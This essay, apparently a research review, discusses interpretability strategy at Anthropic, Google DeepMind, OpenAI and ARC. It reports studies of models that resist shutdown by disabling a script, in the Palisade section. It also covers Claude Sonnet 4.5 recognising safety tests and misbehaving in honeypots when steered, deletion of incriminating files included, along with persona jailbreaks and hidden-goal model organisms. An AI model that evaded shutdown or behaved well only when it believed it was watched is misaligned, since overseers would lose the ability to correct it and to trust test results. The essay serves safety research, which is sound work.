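One commenter asked Ngo whether curiosity, the motive he was praising, had caused the present trouble. Curiosity seemed to have been the main force behind AI progress until perhaps a few years ago, when money and power took over. The commenter was reluctant to encourage more of it, even among safety researchers, because of what Wei Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls illegible problems. Legible problems are ones that company leaders and policymakers can understand, and they are unlikely to release a system while they can see that such a problem is unsolved. They may well release a system whose remaining problems are too obscure for them to notice. A researcher who solves a legible problem out of curiosity could therefore remove the only obstacle to releasing a dangerous system.

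Ngo answered that AI researchers in the first few decades really were trying to understand cognition. He said the field paused that effort when it turned to deep learning, especially the kind that relies on massive scaling, because people preferred to improve scores they could easily measure. He admitted that it is easy to make history fit a theory like this, and suggested checking whether many researchers had stayed away from deep learning because it offered no insight into cognition, as his theory predicts. He suspected they had, but he hadn't looked it up.

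This answer makes it harder to defend curiosity and feedback together. In 2023 Ngo wanted alignment researchers to look for more useful feedback, and in 2025 he blamed easily measured progress for leading AI research away from understanding. The two statements are consistent if feedback is valuable mainly when it helps to answer a deep question. But then researchers need a way to recognise deep questions, and good experimental results will not be enough for that.

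The commenter also argued that the world changes too fast for people to choose well without a lot of explicit reasoning about consequences. Ngo asked for cases where such reasoning had made things go well. The commenter offered the game theory behind nuclear deterrence and the influence of economics on government, but said good examples were scarce because people reason so badly about these things. Ngo accepted the economics example but doubted the deterrence one, because John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, had been very aggressive. He added that people who are bad at a skill should prefer strategies that need little of it. This is a good reason to distrust long theories of impact, but it also applies to Ngo's belief that studying intelligence is safer than engineering, since that too is a prediction about consequences.

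Segerie told Ngo in 2023 that his argument "proves too much", since it would justify almost any basic research. Segerie thought a research direction could be judged only on its particular merits and difficulties. Ngo does argue for interpretability in particular, as the best route to understanding deep learning. But that argument is a short theory of impact, in which interpretability produces understanding and understanding makes AI safer, and critics can question both steps.

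Google DeepMind's team gives Ngo's side more credit than Segerie did. It thinks the most important insights may well come from undirected exploration and that some of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how large a fraction. But they expect the field already has too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind, so they would rather see the next researcher do something more practical.

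### Free exploration at Anthropic

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works much as Ngo recommends, but adds a test at the end. Its members start with an interesting question or some odd behaviour and try whatever occurs to them. They look at a model's features, train probes, steer the model, or write the first words of its answer and see how it continues. The team's work on evaluation awareness, for example, began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered a model towards believing it was in real use.

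*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the project that started with the question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers had three open models answer the same 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They averaged each model's activations for each character and looked for the directions along which the characters differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The model's ordinary assistant persona was almost at the consultant's end.

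The researchers then defined an "Assistant Axis" by subtracting the characters' average activations from the ordinary assistant's. When they steered models away from the assistant, the models became more likely to adopt a role completely. Qwen, a Chinese model, normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, even when instructed to act as an economist. With steering, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo.

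Models also moved along this axis without any steering. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in ones that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. In a separate experiment, the further a model was from the assistant after one exchange, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance only partly explained the harmful answers, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more of them.

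Lu and colleagues ran the objective test last. They set a minimum value along the axis and raised the activations only when they fell below it. They tried this on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful answers. In the two models for which they report results, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

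This result is useful but doesn't solve the problem. Without the intervention, such prompts worked between 65% and 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. The researchers chose the best of many settings by comparing scores on these same tests, which probably inflates the result a little. None of the models was at the frontier, and their reasoning features were absent or switched off.

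The project supports Lindsey's view about the order of work, and Google DeepMind agrees that it might not have succeeded if the team had begun by looking for proxy tasks. The researchers also learned things they would not have learned from a test of resistance to manipulation. For example, they found almost the same directions in a version of one model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, so the assistant persona seems to draw on characters the model had already learned from its training text. But one success is little evidence of how often a month or two of free exploration produces useful results.

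DeepMind's team thinks this style works for Lindsey partly because his group has access to important settings that few people have studied. The group can be among the first to look inside a new frontier model, and it can use Anthropic's private training data. The team also credits the group's excellent research taste, or sense of which leads are worth following. The team considers such access and taste good reasons to relax its own limits on exploration, but does not expect many other researchers to have both.

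The assistant-persona project fits only part of this explanation. Lu and colleagues used models that anybody can download, so privileged access to Anthropic's systems cannot explain their findings. Taste therefore deserves more of the credit, but outsiders struggle to judge it. Ngo says that funders find it hard to tell who will do good research, and even to recognise good research in hindsight. A funder who stops asking for theories of impact has to choose researchers by their taste instead, and if Ngo is right, funders judge that badly too.

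## DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tries not to rely on taste alone when choosing problems. In December 2025 it announced that over the past year it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, that is, working out how a network's parts produce everything it does. The team now picks problems that it thinks people must solve for things to go well with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. It will use any method that works on those problems, including methods that don't involve looking inside the model. It asked other researchers with the same priorities to do the same.

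There were signs of this change before the announcement. Robert Wiblin interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, in July 2025 and reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. Nanda had once thought the field had a low chance of helping enormously, but now thought it had a high chance of helping moderately. In the formula for scaling a bet, he had accepted a smaller reduction in risk in exchange for a higher chance of achieving it.

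### Why the team changed course

One reason is that researchers have more to study. For years they had expected models to behave differently when they recognised a test, but before 2025 they had seen little more than a model remarking that a passage looked planted. Newer models recognise tests often enough to spoil them. Researchers can also build a *model organism*, a model they train to have a particular fault, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study the fault knowing it is there.

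The team was also disappointed by its own and others' progress toward full reverse-engineering. Sparse autoencoders still leave errors that do not seem to be going away. When researchers disable one component of a network, other components often compensate, so the experiment does not cleanly show what the disabled component did. Some networks are designed to be easier to understand, but the team sees no sign that these designs will become cheap enough for leading models.

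Existing methods struggle most with reasoning models and agents, which are now the most important systems. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers. It chooses each word partly at random and then takes that word as input, so techniques that follow small changes smoothly through a calculation don't work. An agent, a model that acts over many steps, also takes in the results of using tools.

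The team does not think the earlier work was wasted. Researchers discovered, for example, that models plan rhymes ahead and have internal signals for whether they recognise a name. But those discoveries needed only a very incomplete understanding of the model. The team suspects that a network has some clear structure behind its most important behaviour, along with many messier, less important rules that also affect how well it performs. The team is content to leave many of those rules unexplained.

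The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether this amounts to giving up. It has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AGI go well, which it thinks does not require anything so complete. Nanda had told Wiblin that no kind of safety research can offer certainty, and that a moderately reliable way of finding deceptive models would be very useful alongside other safeguards. Wiblin added that deception could occur in the parts of a model that nobody understands, so good results should reassure people only somewhat. Combining partial safeguards works well if they fail in different situations, but less well if a model that can hide its intentions from an interpretability tool can usually also pass behavioural tests.

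All this is evidence that full reverse-engineering is hard, but other approaches might be just as hard. The team thinks the best argument for its new approach is that it seems to be working.

### From a theory of impact to a test

One project the team supervised shows the usual order of a focused project. Its theory of impact was that AI would be safer if developers had more control over what a model learns during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Training data can contain misleading cues that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that a very capable model might use to notice it is in training. The North Star was therefore to control what the model learns while the cues stay in the data.

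As a proxy task, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to stop a model from learning such a cue when every training example contained it, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing from the model's activations the directions that corresponded to the unwanted concepts. The same method can prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves much more widely.

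The team judges a proxy task by whether success at it would make researchers more confident that they had made progress toward the North Star. For this to happen, success has to be more likely if the progress is real than if it is not. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that a new lie detector recognises strategic deception and a 50% chance that it only picks up explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". The second kind is the team's own example of a detector that would do well on a benchmark and fail in practice. If every lie in the benchmark comes with an admission, either kind will pass, so the estimate should stay at 50%. If the lies come without admissions, and a good detector would pass 90% of the time and a superficial one 20%, a pass would raise the estimate to about 82%.

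*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It holds that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only when it rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. The superficial detector would have to be unable to pass the proxy test, not just unlikely to. Few experiments on large models could meet that standard, and deciding which of two projects should get more people doesn't require certainty. But the paper is right to focus on rival explanations. Researchers should name the rival explanation before they run the test, and choose a test on which the two explanations predict different results.

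DeepMind's team similarly tells researchers to *red-team* their own work, attacking it as an opponent would. They should regularly ask how the proxy could fail to measure what they care about, and try the method on different data. If the proxy no longer tracks the North Star, they should adjust or replace it. Sometimes there is no decent proxy yet. For example, future models may reason in vectors instead of words, and the team thinks detecting deception in them is extremely important. But so little is known about what those models will be like that the team would usually rather wait.

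Researchers with a task should try the easiest methods first. They can change the prompt, read the model's written reasoning, write the first words of its answer for it, steer it or train a probe. They should design something new only if these methods fail, and should begin by finding out why they failed. The team admits that it is drawn to elaborate techniques, and thinks most interpretability researchers are too. Each added layer brings more settings to tune and more places for bugs, and developers are unlikely to run a very complicated method on a product. Researchers should start with the easy methods even if they chose a problem because they expected only interpretability to solve it, since they may be wrong.

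A proxy task can also test understanding, as long as researchers could fail at it. Researchers who think they know why a model behaved deceptively can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it, and then make the change. Another such task is to find a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model.

### Exploring with a time limit

The team recommends that an exploratory project, which begins without a proxy task, start in a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles future systems in important ways. Examples are the computations of reasoning models and cases of deception in models already in use. The team excludes toy models, very small language models and model organisms because a researcher exploring them freely may discover only quirks. Projects on such models need a convincing North Star and proxy task.

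One commenter thought the opposite was true of model organisms, because researchers can build some of the differences between today's systems and future ones into a model now. For example, beginning a model's answer with "My secret plan is" can reveal secrets, but only because current models do not expect the trick. A model that researchers have warned about it might be a better guide to future systems than an ordinary one. One of the essay's authors replied that a model organism is fine for testing a narrow point like this, but he doubted that exploring one would reveal much of general use. The commenter largely agreed.

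Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team also supervised, studied what a model learns when it is trained to reason. They compared a reasoning model, word by word, with the base model it was built from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued quite well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

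The hybrid is the kind of validation the team asks for at the end of an exploration, because it does not depend on interpretability concepts. By the same standard, a steering vector that makes a model blackmail people more often is better evidence than an SAE feature that seems to represent evaluation awareness.

The team usually limits exploration to two weeks, and one objection is that it is giving up breakthroughs for quick wins. The team concedes that this might be true. It describes the limit as a date when researchers must decide whether to continue. They may spend the next two weeks trying a different approach to the same hard problem, and slower work, such as designing new kinds of network, gets longer. The team uses the limit because it has the impression, though no measurements, that researchers more often persist too long than give up too soon. The objection still has some merit,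 because Anthropic's project on assistant personas went on for a month or two without a clear goal, and a strict two-week limit with one extension might have ended it before it found anything.

As a compromise, less experienced researchers can pick a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days and then reconsider. The team did this with transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, looking for strange behaviour and for signs that training had caused evaluation awareness. It found some evaluation awareness and some apparent frustration, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading". The team says it was much less productive at the same work before it had a North Star in mind.

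### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and evaluation awareness

The team's leading example comes from Anthropic. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in 2025, its measured rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model was recognising the tests. When they steered it away from thinking about tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%. DeepMind's team argues that interpretability researchers had repaired an evaluation that no longer worked, using a very simple method and with little understanding of the model's internals.

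Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which covers the model's safety testing, confirms both numbers but shows that most of the vectors tested had smaller effects. The 0% and the 8% come from 100 "honeypot" prompts, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The researchers tried 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention less often that it might be in a test. For most of them, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%.

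The researchers also ran the experiment on two other sets of prompts.

| Test | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, highest rate with steering | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Even with the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests and partly because it had improved. An earlier version from the same training run reacted more strongly to steering, which fits that conclusion.

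Both companies acknowledge a confounder. A vector meant to represent "this is a test" might also contain something like "behave ethically". Subtracting it would then directly make the model behave worse, and the 8% would not show how the model acts when it believes a situation is real. Anthropic's researchers had some evidence against this, but could not rule it out. Their pairs of prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour, and subtracting ten random SAE features of the same strength as the chosen ones produced no misaligned actions. However, in one example the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it first, which is unusual when models misbehave without steering, so the intervention may just have damaged its judgement.

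The case also shows how hard it is to choose the right score. A vector can stop a model from mentioning tests without stopping it from recognising them. Researchers also cannot look for the vector that causes the most misbehaviour, because that would build the expected answer into the experiment. A model organism could help. Tim Hua describes a parallel project in which researchers trained models to act differently under evaluation. Because they know how such a model behaves outside the test, they can check whether steering brings out that behaviour or a different one.

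DeepMind's team also concludes that a vector from one pair of prompts worked best and that the more elaborate SAEs did not beat it. The system card gives only limited support for this comparison. Anthropic's researchers set the steering strengths by trial and error and did not scale the two kinds of vector to the same size. In longer simulated conversations, the "fake or suspicious content" SAE feature was one of the two vectors that most clearly increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. Even if the two methods worked equally well, the advice to begin with simple methods would still hold, because one takes only two prompts and the other needs a second network.

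In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda told an audience that, after subtracting the vector, Anthropic could go back to applying its misalignment tests. Anthropic was more cautious. It recommended examining models' internals before every major release, but thought the results strongly suggested that more realistic tests were needed. Nobody knew how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave when it believed the stakes were real, and the steering experiment could not measure this.

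### Models that avoid shutdown

The team's other main example did not involve looking inside the model. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, had given AI models a series of maths problems to solve through a computer's command line. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that a message partway through told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model that still answered later problems counted as resisting. Some models disabled the script, occasionally even when told to allow the shutdown.

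DeepMind's team repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ultimate goal was to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned is misaligned or has a harmless explanation. A researcher began by reading the model's written reasoning. Gemini often wrote that it had been told to finish the problems and could not do so if it was shut down. Sometimes it wrote that the shutdown script might be the real puzzle, because the maths was so easy.

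Models' written reasoning can misrepresent how they reached a decision. Nanda had worked on a study in which models gave inconsistent answers to the same comparison when its order was reversed, but never mentioned the order in their reasoning. So the team treated the reasoning as a source of hypotheses and tested them by changing the prompt. When they told Gemini that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, it always complied. In a harsher variation, discussed in Wiblin's interview with Nanda, they told Gemini that the operators would delete it and replace it with a better model, and it still allowed the shutdown.

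This is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in Gemini, since such a drive should have appeared most clearly when deletion was certain. It is weaker evidence for the team's conclusion that the model was simply confused, because a model with a mild preference for continuing to run might also obey a clear order.

Other models may behave differently. Google DeepMind reports that Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown despite the clearer instruction. DeepMind's researchers could not properly investigate these models because another company owns them, but they guess that training on code makes a model treat the script as another puzzle. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that for twelve of the models Palisade tested, most of the results could count as evidence against widespread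 resistance.

Nanda had started the project because he thought the behaviour might be a real danger. He wants decision-makers to believe his team when it raises an alarm, so it has to tell them when a demonstration turns out to be less frightening than it looked. The case supports his advice to begin with simple methods. But he also remarks that anybody could have done the study with a good open model, so it is poor evidence that the work needed interpretability researchers. The team would answer that their habits transfer, particularly testing several explanations for a behaviour, though other scientists do that too.

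### What the approach assumes

Google DeepMind names two premises on which much of its argument depends. One is that the researchers mainly want AGI to go well. North Stars are less useful to someone who mainly wants to understand networks, although the team thinks that person should still test insights on objective tasks. The other is that research should have an impact within about ten years.

The team regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. It does not claim that the work is useless or should stop, but thinks the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on a task that matters for safety. Its more controversial claim is that ambitious projects should face the same kind of test as pragmatic ones. The team would welcome a complex method from reverse-engineering if it beat the alternatives on an important task, but a lower reconstruction error would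 not be enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, likewise treats the pragmatic approach as one of six research orientations, with ambitious interpretability as another, and lists the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

Someone who expects AGI to work very differently from current language models will have little trust in tasks on current models. The team points out that this doubt would count against nearly all experimental safety research. It expects dangerous systems to look fairly similar to today's if they arrive soon, and it expects that a strategy of trying hard to understand the newest models can adapt if the technology changes. For anyone still unconvinced, it suggests topics that have stayed relevant through several changes of design, such as how networks represent more features than they have neurons.

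Others may suspect that the team wants to prove its usefulness to Google. The team denies this and says that Google gives it a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. It also mentions people outside the AGI companies who had argued for a broadly similar approach, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt. This outside agreement is the better defence, because employees are badly placed to judge how their employer's interests affect their own thinking.

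### When the score replaces understanding

In May 2026, Yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the approach measures interpretability research both by what researchers learn about how a model works and by whether they improve a chosen result, such as the rate of deception. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Yogesh expects the second to dominate because an improved number is easier to recognise than an insight. Interpretability researchers would then have to compete with methods that avoid the extra work of dealing with a model's internals. Projects would survive if they beat those methods, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model.

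Yogesh's example is the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Anthropic had published that month. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system of two language models. The *verbalizer* receives an activation from the model under study and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers train the two together, rewarding the verbalizer when the reconstruction comes close. They measure success like this:

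**Fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)**

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A paragraph can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. Two copies of the original model produced nonsense at first, so the researchers gave both some preliminary training. They took passages of text, recorded the model's activation at the end of each one, and had another Claude model summarise the passage. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This alone brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far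 from its starting point.

NLAs helped in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLA's paragraphs suggested that it kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In a separate test, AI agents had to identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with an NLA did better than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

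The explanations also contain false statements. For a text about a dynasty, an NLA's explanation might include a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme was usually right even when the detail was wrong, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations at several neighbouring words. They also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not mention. They couldn't directly check what the model believed, so they tested whether the measurement changed as it should. The explanations indicated awareness more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic.

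Yogesh thinks NLAs will fail by both measures in the long run. People cannot trace a sentence in the explanation back to a part of the activation, so they gain no understanding of the mechanism. The verbalizer is also a language model that can draw its own inferences, as Anthropic's researchers admit. It might report that a model was thinking about being tested when nothing in the activation represented that.

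The example does not fit the first half of the argument very well. NLAs beat their baselines in the auditing test, so they are not a case of interpretability losing to something simpler. The researchers also trained them to reduce reconstruction error, the sort of internal measure that DeepMind's team distrusts, rather than to improve a safety score. They used outside tasks only to check the result.

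Later work gives more support to the complaint about understanding. An explanation could identify an activation without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The paper also compares an ordinary NLA with one that had an implausible starting point. An AI judge eventually rated 7.6% of the first one's claims as plausible, and 0.7% of the second one's. If training for reconstruction reliably moved explanations toward the truth, the starting point should have mattered less. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also warns that such explanations can leave out information or add believable details that the activation does not support.

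Other evidence is favourable. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, worked with models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the difference to an NLA, which recovered the word for most of the models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets harder tasks, such as identifying an essay writer's native language from the activations of a model reading the essay. To check that the model could not simply have stated the answer, the experimenters first asked it directly in 32 different wordings. Because tests like these have right answers, researchers can use them to distinguish true explanations from plausible but false ones.

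For now, the safest way to use an NLA is as a source of leads, as in the Russian example. Anyone could have seen the faulty training data there, even if every sentence of the NLA's explanation had been wrong.

DeepMind's team can reply to Yogesh that understanding already counts under its rules, since making correct predictions about a model is a valid proxy task. That protects work on understanding within a single project. But when two projects compete for the same researchers, one that has halved a model's rate of deception will be easier to defend than one that correctly predicted how the model would respond to an odd prompt. Yogesh's worry is most plausible when a laboratory is deciding which projects to expand.

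## The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, still wants to understand neural networks completely. He published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) in December 2025, while the field was discussing DeepMind's change of course. In it, he accepts that less ambitious work becomes useful sooner, but gives two reasons to pursue full understanding anyway. These are his personal views, which OpenAI's interpretability team may not share.

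His first reason is that observing a model's behaviour is often not enough to determine which explanation of the model is right. A model that is scheming, or secretly working toward aims of its own, may act just like a well-aligned one. Gao compares the problem to finding a fault in software. A programmer can add lines that print values, but she learns only a little from each run and may piece together a misleading picture. With a debugger, which lets her pause the program and look inside, she may suddenly notice several wrong assumptions she didn't know she was making.

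Gao's second reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should prefer knowledge that will still apply to it. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point. People who repair software by changing settings until it works have no idea when it will next break. Developers who know why an alignment method works can judge which changes to a model would make the method fail, and may at least get a warning before it does.

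Together the two reasons amount to a theory of impact, although he doesn't call them one:

1. Researchers learn to explain small networks completely.
2. What they learn lets them explain larger networks, and eventually the systems that could cause a catastrophe.
3. The explanations show whether a model is scheming and why an alignment method works.
4. Developers repair or withhold dangerous models, and replace methods before they fail.

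Gao mostly argues for the third step. For the second, he hopes that researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2 from a fully interpretable GPT-1, the first and smallest of OpenAI's GPT models. He admits that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks researchers should make big bets that could bring large benefits. In the formula for scaling a bet, he claims high relevance and a large reduction in risk, with an uncertain chance of technical success. Such a programme needs experiments that show whether its chance of success is improving.

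The debugger comparison gives Gao's case for full understanding less support than he wants, because a programmer with a debugger usually inspects a few values near the fault and never understands the whole program. One commenter pointed out that Gao had not called his essay a vision for debugging, and that such a vision would look quite different.

### Measuring progress toward full understanding

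Gao thinks ambitious interpretability has surprisingly good feedback. Full understanding has no exact definition, but neither does AGI, and AI developers have still made models more capable quickly by using imperfect scores. He wants scores based on two ideas.

*Feature quality* is about whether people can explain when a feature is active. Suppose a researcher thinks that a feature responds to text inside quotation marks. Another person or model uses only that explanation to guess how active the feature will be at each word of a new text. The researcher then puts these guesses into the network in place of the real activations. If the network performs as well as before, the explanation has captured the parts of the feature's activity that affect performance.

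*Circuit faithfulness* is whether a circuit does what researchers say it does. They usually test this with an ablation, which disables part of the network. In a *mean ablation*, they freeze a component at its average activation so it can no longer respond to the input. They first freeze everything outside the circuit. If the network can still do the task, the circuit is sufficient. They then restore everything else and freeze only the circuit. If the network now fails, the circuit is necessary.

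If researchers freeze components at their average activations over examples of the task alone, those components can still carry whatever the examples have in common, such as the fact that the text is computer code. Averaging over all kinds of training text removes most of this information. *Causal scrubbing* is stricter still. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs where their explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. This tests the role they have given each component as well as their list of components.

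According to Gao, the strongest metrics that researchers can think of give every existing technique a score of "precisely zero". He doesn't show a calculation, but Ryan Greenblatt had noted in 2023 that replacing parts of a model with explanations of them usually made it perform worse than a much smaller model. In those cases, a metric that gave credit only for beating the smaller model would give a score of zero.

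A test that every technique fails cannot show which technique is better, so researchers start with weaker tests and move to stronger ones as techniques improve. But a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than last year's, so researchers have little incentive to write a paper about it. To fix this, Gao wants the field to value rigour more. His scores are evidence about technical success, and DeepMind's team would still want to see ambitious work succeed on an outside task.

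### Networks with most of their connections removed

Much of Gao's optimism comes from his team's experiments. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. To force the models to be simple, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network after each training step and set the rest to zero. They began with a full network and gradually allowed fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many other neurons.

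The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close text with a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, an automatic search found the smallest circuit that still met a fixed standard with the rest of the model frozen at its average over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary networks, with nearly all their weights in use) that predicted code about equally well. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance.

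The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head is a component that brings information forward from earlier in the text. When the model has to close the quotation, one of these heads uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines which mark the model writes. The researchers' diagram has 12 nodes and nine connections, and they say it omits nothing.

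Another circuit is better evidence of understanding, because the researchers used it to predict mistakes. To close a list in Python, a model has to detect whether the list is inside another list, which requires two closing brackets. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. For the same number of brackets, the average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two brackets among 20 symbols give an average of 0.1, but two among 200 give 0.01, which is less than a single bracket among 20 gives. The model should therefore close a long nested list as if it were a simple one. It did so even with the whole network running, and dense models of similar ability could be made to fail in the same way.

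Gao compares these results with the 2022 study of the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. Segerie had found this circuit very hard to explain.

| | Name circuit, 2022 | Weight-sparse circuits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | An existing dense model | New models, trained to be sparse |
| Size of circuit | Over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels | About half a dozen channels and neurons |
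| Layers that process each word separately | Left unexplained | Included |
| Average used for ablation | Over examples of the task | Over all the training data |

Two dozen heads with 64 channels each have more than 1,500 channels in total, so the reduction is very large. But the comparison makes the newer method look better than it is, as Gao partly concedes, because his team built networks to be readable, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. The OpenAI researchers also worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main channels of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubted that anybody could trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

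Compute is a bigger obstacle. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models to reach the frontier, and they have not yet managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also acknowledge that very capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit the ambitious programme.

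The researchers see two ways forward. One is to build readable models with up to roughly the ability of GPT-3 and check whether the same patterns appear in dense models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In a first test, the researchers changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, then translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second example had a weaker effect. Researchers might use bridges to explain only one part of a large model's behaviour, such as how it handles deception. This aim is much narrower than understanding the model fully, and DeepMind's team could easily adopt it.

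Gao warned that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the sparse models were generally much harder to interpret than the ones in his team's selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, unlike those in a dense model tested for comparison. Someone would still have to explain what all those weights do together.

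### How well do people understand tiny networks?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, thinks ambitious researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. In January 2026, after the exchange between DeepMind and Gao, it released *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases containing networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They worked hard on one with 432 but failed to fully understand it.

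The networks that ARC studied longest take a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. Researchers would normally measure such a network's accuracy by running it on many random lists. ARC wants them to deduce the accuracy from the weights without running the network on any lists. The deduction passes ARC's practical test if it comes at least as close to the true accuracy as an estimate from random lists that uses the same amount of computation.

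ARC has a stricter test for full understanding, which measures surprise in bits. Researchers add up the surprise in every fact about the weights that they had to check and could not have expected, plus any surprise that remains after their explanation. The total should not exceed the amount of optimisation used to select the network.

One example is a network with ten parameters that handles lists of two numbers. ARC's researchers proved that it can go wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal, and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Finding the rate by trial would have taken tens of thousands of lists. The explanation had about 40 bits of surprise, 22 of which came from two pairs of quantities that training had made equal to within one part in 2,048. Because training probably had to produce that near-equality for the network to work so well,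 ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

The researchers had checked the possible cases one by one, which soon becomes infeasible because the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. For the 32-parameter network, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the accuracy of sampling.

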